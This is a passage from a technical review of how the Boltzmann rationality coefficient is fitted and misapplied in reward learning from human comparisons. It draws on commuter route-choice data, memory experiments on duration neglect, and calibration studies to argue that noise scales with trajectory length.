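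These separate values are hard to compare across distances because each pair is rescaled to its own range. Suppose the routes for one commute differ by at most 5 minutes and those for another by at most 30. Rescaling sets both ranges to 1. If travel time were the only attribute and both commutes had the same coefficient per minute, β would be six times as large for the second. If instead the range and the commuters' errors both grew in proportion to the length of the commute, β would stay the same. A constant β after rescaling would therefore indicate a noise exponent of 1, while a constant β per minute would indicate an exponent of 0.

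The analysis of distance and transfers is more about the weights than β. For some pairs, the fitted coefficient on travel time was negative, as if commuters preferred slower routes. These pairs had more transfers and longer commutes, with a median of 42 minutes against 31 for the others. Pairs with a negative coefficient on distance also had longer trips, at 16.9 km against 11.8 km. Zheng and colleagues attribute the negative signs to features missing from the model. For example, a commuter may take a slow local train to get a seat, or wait a long time after narrowly missing a connection. They estimate the burden of a transfer as equal to about 7 to 15 minutes of travel for short and medium distances, and they identify long commutes with several transfers as a main source of difficulty for the model.

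Calculating β squares each coefficient, which removes its sign. Suppose commuters on one line avoid slow routes with a coefficient of 1, and those on another seem to seek them out with a coefficient of −1. If their other coefficients are equal, both groups have the same β. Here β measures how closely choices follow the fitted cost, even if that cost is lower for slower routes. Zheng and colleagues call this *choice determinism*, which is a more accurate name than rationality. A β fitted separately to long commutes could therefore stay high while the choices moved further from what a time-saving traveller would do.

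### Remembered episodes and duration neglect

The travel models all assume that people care about the total cost of a trip, and differ only in how the errors grow. Experiments on memory give reason to doubt that people add up an experience at all. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

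Suppose each second at 14°C has a reward of −1 and each extra second in the long trial has an average reward of −0.8. The short trial then has a return of −60 and the long one −84, so with any positive β on the return, most people would choose the short trial. The average reward per second is −1 for the short trial and −0.93 for the long one, which favours the long trial. A β of about 12 on this average would reproduce the observed 69%. Errors that grow with duration can't explain the result, because they don't reverse a preference.

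Kahneman and colleagues explained the choices by the peak–end rule, under which people remember an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. The long trial had the same worst moment as the short one but a milder end. Simple averaging makes the same prediction here, so the experiment counts against summing but doesn't show which of the two rules is right.

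Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they asked patients to rate their pain during a colonoscopy and to judge the whole procedure afterwards. The worst and final moments predicted the later judgements well, but the duration, which ranged from a few minutes to over an hour, had almost no relation to them. In a meta-analysis of 174 results, Alaybek and colleagues (2022) found that duration had essentially no effect on overall evaluations, and that the peak–end rule predicted them about as well as the plain average did.

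Duration does matter in some settings. Schreiber and Kahneman (2000) found that people judged longer unpleasant noises to be worse, but the effects of duration and loudness added rather than multiplied. If people were summing rewards over time, the effects would multiply, because an extra ten seconds of a loud noise should do more harm than an extra ten seconds of a quiet one. Travel time is also one of the main things commuters compare when choosing a route.

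A person who follows the peak–end rule would judge long trajectories little more reliably than short ones, even if they perceived every moment correctly. Consider the two drivers from earlier, one smooth in 70% of minutes and the other in 60%. Any long drive by either driver contains both smooth and stop-and-go minutes, so the peaks match and only the last minute separates the drives. The passenger would prefer the smoother driver about 55% of the time, whether the drives last ten minutes or 100. A passenger who added up the minutes perfectly would prefer the smoother driver about 68% of the time at ten minutes and 93% at 100. An analyst who fitted β to the peak–end passenger's choices using summed rewards would see β fall with length, and could mistake the passenger's different way of judging for growing noise.

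People who label recordings for reward learning are more like the participants in these experiments than like commuters, because they judge an episode after watching it. The similarity is weak for very short clips. The raters of Christiano and colleagues watched less than two seconds at a time, compared with a minute or more in the cold-water trials, so duration neglect could have little effect on their judgments. The memory experiments are more relevant to a rater who watches two complete drives and then says which was better.

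## Fitting the coefficient and using it on another task

The transport studies could estimate β because their costs came in known units, such as kilometres and minutes. A system learning a passenger's preferences has no such unit, because it also has to learn how much the passenger values a smooth minute. It can therefore estimate only the product of β and that value, however many comparisons it collects.

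### Ways to fix the reward scale

*Preselection Bandits* (2019) notes that in Luce's model, multiplying every option's score by the same constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so analysts have to normalize the scores. In the Boltzmann model, a score is exp(β·R), so multiplying every score by a constant amounts to adding the same reward to every option. Normalizing the scores therefore fixes only the zero point of the rewards, and the designer must also fix the size of a unit of reward.

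In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) fixes the utility scale by assigning 0 to the worst possible outcome and 1 to the best. Choices then determine the coefficient if the options' expected utilities are known and not all equal. Helzner warns that the resulting values are comparable only within one experimental design, because a different set of outcomes would change the scale.

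Drives of different lengths raise the same problem as the Tokyo commuters' rescaled costs. Whether the passenger counts as "equally rational" on ten-minute and 100-minute drives depends on whether the designer divides all returns by the same number or divides each return by the maximum for a drive of that length.

Money can also fix the scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) models people who compare options that come with payments. For the passenger, the model would be

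log-odds of A over B = β × (difference in payment) + β·w × (difference in smooth minutes)

where w is the unknown value of a smooth minute. If an extra dollar raises the log-odds by 0.5 and an extra smooth minute raises them by 1, then β is 0.5 per dollar and a smooth minute is worth two dollars. This assumes that every dollar matters equally to the passenger.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) learn rewards and reliability together from comparisons of language-model answers. In their model, β is a function of information about the rater, such as age. The designer must specify part of that function in advance, because the comparisons alone aren't enough to separate it from the reward. A similar approach could work for length. If a smooth minute is worth the same in a drive of any length, and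 the designer can count the smooth minutes, setting β = 1 for ten-minute drives is enough to estimate β for 100-minute drives relative to that value.

### Calibration with a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues fix the scale by telling people what to aim for. They show a person a reward function, such as a number of points for each tile colour, and ask for feedback that serves it. They then fit β by maximum likelihood:

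fitted β = the β that maximizes the sum over answers of { β·r(choice) − log[sum over options j of exp(β·r(j))] }

Because r is known, only β has to be fitted. At the β that maximizes the likelihood, the average expected reward under the model equals the average reward the person obtained. If the passenger picks the better drive in 73 of 100 comparisons where the rewards differ by 1, the fitted β is log(73/27), or about 0.99.

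In their simulations, Ghosal and colleagues scaled every reward function so that the squares of its four colour values added up to 1, so a learner with the wrong β couldn't compensate by rescaling the rewards. For calibration, they again used five responses under each of four known rewards. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, a learner with a fitted β did about as well as one given the true β. A learner with β fixed at 1 did much worse when the person was very noisy, but hardly worse when the person was more reliable than β = 1 implies.

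Assuming too low a β did make the learned reward values less accurate, although they led to equally good behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the learned values may differ from the true ones by a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Another possible reason is that assuming a lot of noise leaves many candidate rewards plausible, and averaging over them shrinks the estimate towards zero.

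The paper reports mean errors in the fitted β of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops, but does not specify whether these are absolute or relative. An average relative error of 6% from 20 comparisons would be implausibly small. A comparison is most informative about β when the person has a 92% chance of being right, and even 20 of these leave a standard error of about a third of β.

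Calibration tasks can also be too easy. As Helzner notes, if a person picks the best option every time, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so no finite value fits best. Suppose the designer calibrates on 20 pairs of 100-minute drives with a gap of 0.1 per minute. If the passenger's errors are independent from minute to minute, the passenger has a 44% chance of getting all 20 answers right. Calibration on long drives therefore needs pairs with smaller gaps per minute.

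A fitted β is useful only if it carries over from the calibration rewards to the unknown reward. It did for the short-sighted demonstrators described earlier. For simulated people who overrated the chance of good outcomes, Ghosal and colleagues found that the best-fitting β varied more from one reward function to another, and fitting β was no better than assuming β = 1.

### The study with seven people

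Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person saw five reward functions and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. For each function, the team fitted β to the person's data from the other four and then inferred the remaining one, which gave 35 trials.

The team made the demonstrations difficult on purpose. The marker moved six steps per second and kept moving in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw both paths, along with the number of steps spent on each colour.

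Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02). The benefit was larger when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Fitting β made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly. The evidence is probably weaker than the p-values indicate, because the analysis appears to treat the 35 trials as independent, even though each person contributed five trials that shared most of their calibration data.

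The study can't show how β changes with length. All trajectories were limited to 25 steps, or about four seconds of play. The comparison screen also let people multiply the step counts by the displayed points instead of watching or remembering a trajectory. Errors in that arithmetic don't necessarily grow with length, the way errors in judging a drive might.

Calibration is also hard to use outside such games. A rater can easily apply points for tile colours, but it is unclear what known reward a designer could give someone judging whether an essay is helpful. Kaufmann and colleagues consider calibration infeasible for most tasks. Ghosal and colleagues suggest fitting β to ordinary feedback by averaging over possible rewards, but this still requires a prior that fixes the reward scale.

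A person's β also doesn't seem to carry over well between tasks. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* reports a preregistered comparison of coefficients fitted to the same people in different decision tasks. Even the two most closely related coefficients had a correlation of only 0.23, or 0.35 after allowing for estimation error, so the coefficient from one task explained at most about 12% of the variation between people in the other. A high correlation would have shown only that the same people are noisier in both tasks, not that β keeps its value.

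### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues use three propositions to explain why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. The first is that if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes.

The proof of this claim has a gap. It shows that the chosen option is best under the true reward, but the claim requires that the true reward explain the choice best. Suppose the passenger cares only about smoothness and correctly picks a drive with one more smooth minute, which also happens to have four more quiet minutes. At an assumed β of 1, a reward of 1 per smooth minute gives that choice a probability of 73%, while a reward of 1 per quiet minute gives it 98%, so the learner would favour the wrong reward. Such coincidences should mostly cancel out over many varied comparisons, and raising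 the assumed β never makes a correct choice less likely under the true reward.

The second proposition is that a learner becomes more confident as its assumed β rises, but the proof covers only the two extremes. At β = 0, every reward explains a choice equally well, so the learner keeps its prior beliefs. As β grows without limit, the learner rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best. Between these extremes, confidence can rise and then fall.

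The third proposition, mentioned earlier, limits how well the true reward can explain a choice that falls short of the best option:

likelihood of the true reward ≤ exp(−assumed β × shortfall)

For a mistake that loses 1 unit of reward, this limit is 0.37 at an assumed β of 1 and 0.000045 at 10. Correct choices have no comparable effect in the other direction, because the probability of a correct choice between two options is at most 1, twice its probability under random choice. The probability of a wrong choice can be arbitrarily close to zero. One mistake can therefore outweigh many correct answers if the learner assumes too high a β. If it assumes too low a β, it learns less from each answer, but more answers can make up for that.

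More recent simulations gave similar results. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used experts with four values of β, whose behavior ranged from random to optimal, and trained a learner with each of the four values on each expert. The tests covered 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, with 30 random seeds. Slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, an underestimate worked better than the true value, but this advantage shrank with more demonstrations.

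### From ten minutes to 100

Suppose a designer fits β = 1 to the passenger's choices on ten-minute drives, then uses that value for 100-minute drives with the same gap of 0.1 per minute. By the earlier calculations, the value is right if the passenger's errors have a fixed size, too high by a factor of 3.2 if they are independent from minute to minute, and too high by a factor of ten if they are proportional to the drive's length. The model gives a wrong choice on the longer drives a probability of 0.000045, but the true probability is 0.041 with independent errors and 0.27 with proportional ones.

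If the reward scale is fixed, this can badly mislead a learner that has only a few answers. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on whether the passenger values smooth minutes or stop-and-go minutes at 1 each. It receives five comparisons of 100-minute drives from a passenger whose errors are proportional to length. There is a 12% chance that the passenger picks the less smooth drive at least three times. If that happens, the learner's odds that the passenger prefers stop-and-go traffic would be at least 22,000 to 1. With the correct β of 0.1, three wrong answers out of five would give odds of only 2.7 to 1, which further answers could easily reverse.

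When the exponent is unknown but probably lies between 0 and 1, it is therefore safer for longer drives to divide β by the ratio of the new length to the old. If the errors have a fixed size, this does little harm. The passenger would almost certainly get all five comparisons right, and a learner that assumed β = 0.1 would still favour the true reward by 148 to 1. For shorter drives, it is safer to leave β unchanged. Proportional errors would imply a β of 10 for one-minute drives, and a designer who assumed that value could overestimate β tenfold.

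### Pooling drives of different lengths

A learner that can scale its rewards freely avoids this problem if all its data come from 100-minute drives, because smaller rewards compensate for the error.

That no longer works when the data mix lengths. Suppose half the comparisons are between ten-minute drives and half between 100-minute drives, and the passenger is right 73.1% of the time at both lengths. If x is the fitted log-odds at ten minutes, the model's log-odds at 100 minutes must be 10x. The best fit satisfies

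[0.731 − σ(x)] + 10 × [0.731 − σ(10x)] = 0

where σ is the logistic function. The solution is x ≈ 0.11. Errors at 100 minutes have ten times the weight in this equation because changing β changes the log-odds there ten times as much. The fit therefore nearly matches the long drives and misses the short ones. The table also shows a passenger whose errors are independent from minute to minute.

| Errors | Right at 10 minutes | Model at 10 minutes | Right at 100 minutes | Model at 100 minutes |
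|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (a = 1/2) | 73.1% | 58.9% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| Proportional (a = 1) | 73.1% | 52.8% | 73.1% | 75.1% |

Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't improve the fit. But the designer can easily detect the mismatch by checking accuracy separately at each length. With 100 comparisons of ten-minute drives, the difference between 73.1% and 52.8% is more than four standard errors.

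Pooling can also distort the learner's estimate of what the passenger wants. Suppose the ten-minute drives differ only in smoothness and the 100-minute drives only in quietness. The passenger values a smooth minute and a quiet minute equally, and picks the better drive 73.1% of the time when it has one more smooth minute out of ten or ten more quiet minutes out of 100. A learner that uses β = 1 for both lengths infers that a smooth minute is worth 1 and a quiet minute 0.1. A car trained on these rewards would give up nine quiet minutes for one smooth minute. Rescaling all the rewards can't fix this, because the error is in their ratio.

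### Models in which β varies

The simplest remedy is to fit a separate β for each kind of feedback, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend. This also helps a learner choose which feedback to request. In one of their simulations, the true β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, and a learner that assumed 1 for both chose poor queries. A learner that applied a β fitted on ten-minute drives to 100-minute drives might similarly request too many comparisons of long drives, because it would expect almost no errors.

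*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) writes a single β for all kinds of feedback. *MAVRL* (2026) has separate coefficients for comparisons and demonstrations, but its simulated judge uses β = 5 both for ten-step segments in grid worlds and for 32-step segments elsewhere. Unless the returns are normalized, a per-step reward gap that makes the judge pick the better segment 73.1% of the time over ten steps makes it do so 96.1% of the time over 32. Separate coefficients for each feedback type don't correct for differences in length within a type.

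Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β depend on the state, so that a person can be skilled in some situations and clumsy in others. The exponent becomes a sum over the states visited, with each state's reward multiplied by that state's β. Data from one person isn't enough to separate reward from β, so Lerner assumes that several people share the same goals but differ in skill. The model recovered the correct parameters from simulated agents in a small grid world, but Lerner did not run the planned experiments with human data.

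A low β in this model also acts more like indifference than like noise. Suppose β is 0.1 on motorways and 1 on city streets, and a passenger compares a motorway drive worth 20 with a city drive worth 5. The weighted sums are 2 and 5, so the model predicts that the passenger will choose the worse drive 95% of the time. A person who found motorways hard to judge would choose the worse drive less than half the time. The model doesn't solve the length problem either, because its weighted sum still grows with the number of steps.

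Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on the pair of trajectories and on the person who compares them. A positive β multiplies the whole difference in return, so it can make a choice noisier but can't make the lower-return trajectory the more likely choice. They simulated four teachers, each reliable on a different range of trajectories, in two robot-control tasks. The table gives the mean final reward and standard deviation over five runs.

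| How the system chooses a teacher | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β for the pair | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The gain in walking is clear, but the gain in pole balancing is less than two standard errors. The system also had access to every teacher's β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be possible with real people. Their β can be any function of the pair, so it could fall with segment length, but they did not test whether it does.

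Horter and colleagues lower β for answers that look biased. They ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the response a rater chose reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. They tested this on a collection of about 29,000 test questions about cognitive biases, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The resulting model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Models trained on the same labels with a fixed β were right only about 1.7% of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

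A fixed β was bound to fail on these labels because it gives every answer the same weight, so the biased majority wins whatever the value of β. For the correct answer to win, its β has to be more than three times that of the biased answer. The method therefore depends on how well the language model detects bias. For the 21 types of bias that it detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types it detected less than 55% of the time, the difference was at most one percentage point.

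This β is better understood as a weight on the evidence than as a measure of how people choose, because it depends on which answer the person gave. Suppose the correct response is better than the biased one by 1, and β is 1 if the person chooses the correct response and 0.1 if they choose the biased one. The formula then gives the two choices probabilities of 73.1% and 47.5%, which add up to more than 100%. A designer could down-weight answers about long drives in the same way, but would still need to know by how much.

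### Fitting the noise exponent

A more direct remedy would be to measure how β changes with length. The designer would collect comparisons at several lengths under a reward of known scale and fit two numbers, β at ten minutes and the noise exponent a:

log-odds = β₁₀ × (T/10)^(−a) × (difference in return)

The designer would then predict accuracy at a length left out of the fit and check the prediction against new answers. No published study appears to have done this with human preference data. Knox and colleagues varied segment length only with simulated labels, and the Copenhagen cycling study tested its model on randomly selected trips rather than on trips of an unseen length.

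The experiment can be small. With 100 comparisons at ten minutes and 100 at 100 minutes, the standard error of the exponent would be about 0.14 if the passenger is right 73% of the time, and about 0.09 if the gaps are chosen so that the passenger is right 92% of the time. Either error would be small enough to distinguish an exponent of 1/2 from 1.

Choosing the right gap also matters for the test at the unseen length. Suppose β₁₀ = 1, and the new drives last 300 minutes and differ by ten smooth minutes in total. The predictions are then as follows.

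| Exponent | Predicted accuracy at 300 minutes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% |
| 1/2 | 86.1% |
| 0.7 | 71.6% |
| 1 | 58.3% |

The passenger should watch the drives without an on-screen count of smooth minutes, which would turn the task into arithmetic, as in the study with seven people. Offering different payments along with the drives would fix the scale without telling the passenger what to value. The results would still be hard to interpret if the passenger judged drives by their peaks and endings, because the fitted exponent would reflect a different way of judging as well as growing errors.

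### What to report with β

A report of β should also state at least the scale of the rewards, the horizon, the discount factor and the accuracy that β implies at a given reward gap. For the passenger, a full report could be: "β = 1 per smooth minute, fitted to comparisons of ten-minute drives without discounting; the passenger picks the better drive 73% of the time when it has one more smooth minute." For demonstrations, the report should also give the length of a time step and the accuracy of a single decision.

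*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows why β alone isn't enough to compare experts' reliability across tasks. Its simulated experts had coefficients of 2 in grid worlds, 3 in a moon-landing game and 5 in a highway simulator, with discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.95 respectively. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, whereas a whole highway episode can earn at most 30. The moon-landing expert's lower coefficient therefore doesn't mean that it was less reliable than the highway expert. The paper reports the reward scales and discount factors but not how often each expert chose the best action, which would be easier to compare.

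The discount factor is easy to leave out because it often seems like a technical setting. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* observes that designers typically choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and that the value that produced a given behaviour can be difficult to work out.

If a report gives accuracy at two lengths with the same per-step gap, readers can estimate the noise exponent themselves. With log-odds L₁ at length T₁ and L₂ at length T₂,

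a = 1 − log(L₂/L₁) / log(T₂/T₁)

For example, accuracies of 73.1% at ten minutes and 95.9% at 100 minutes correspond to log-odds of 1 and 3.16, which give an exponent of 1/2.
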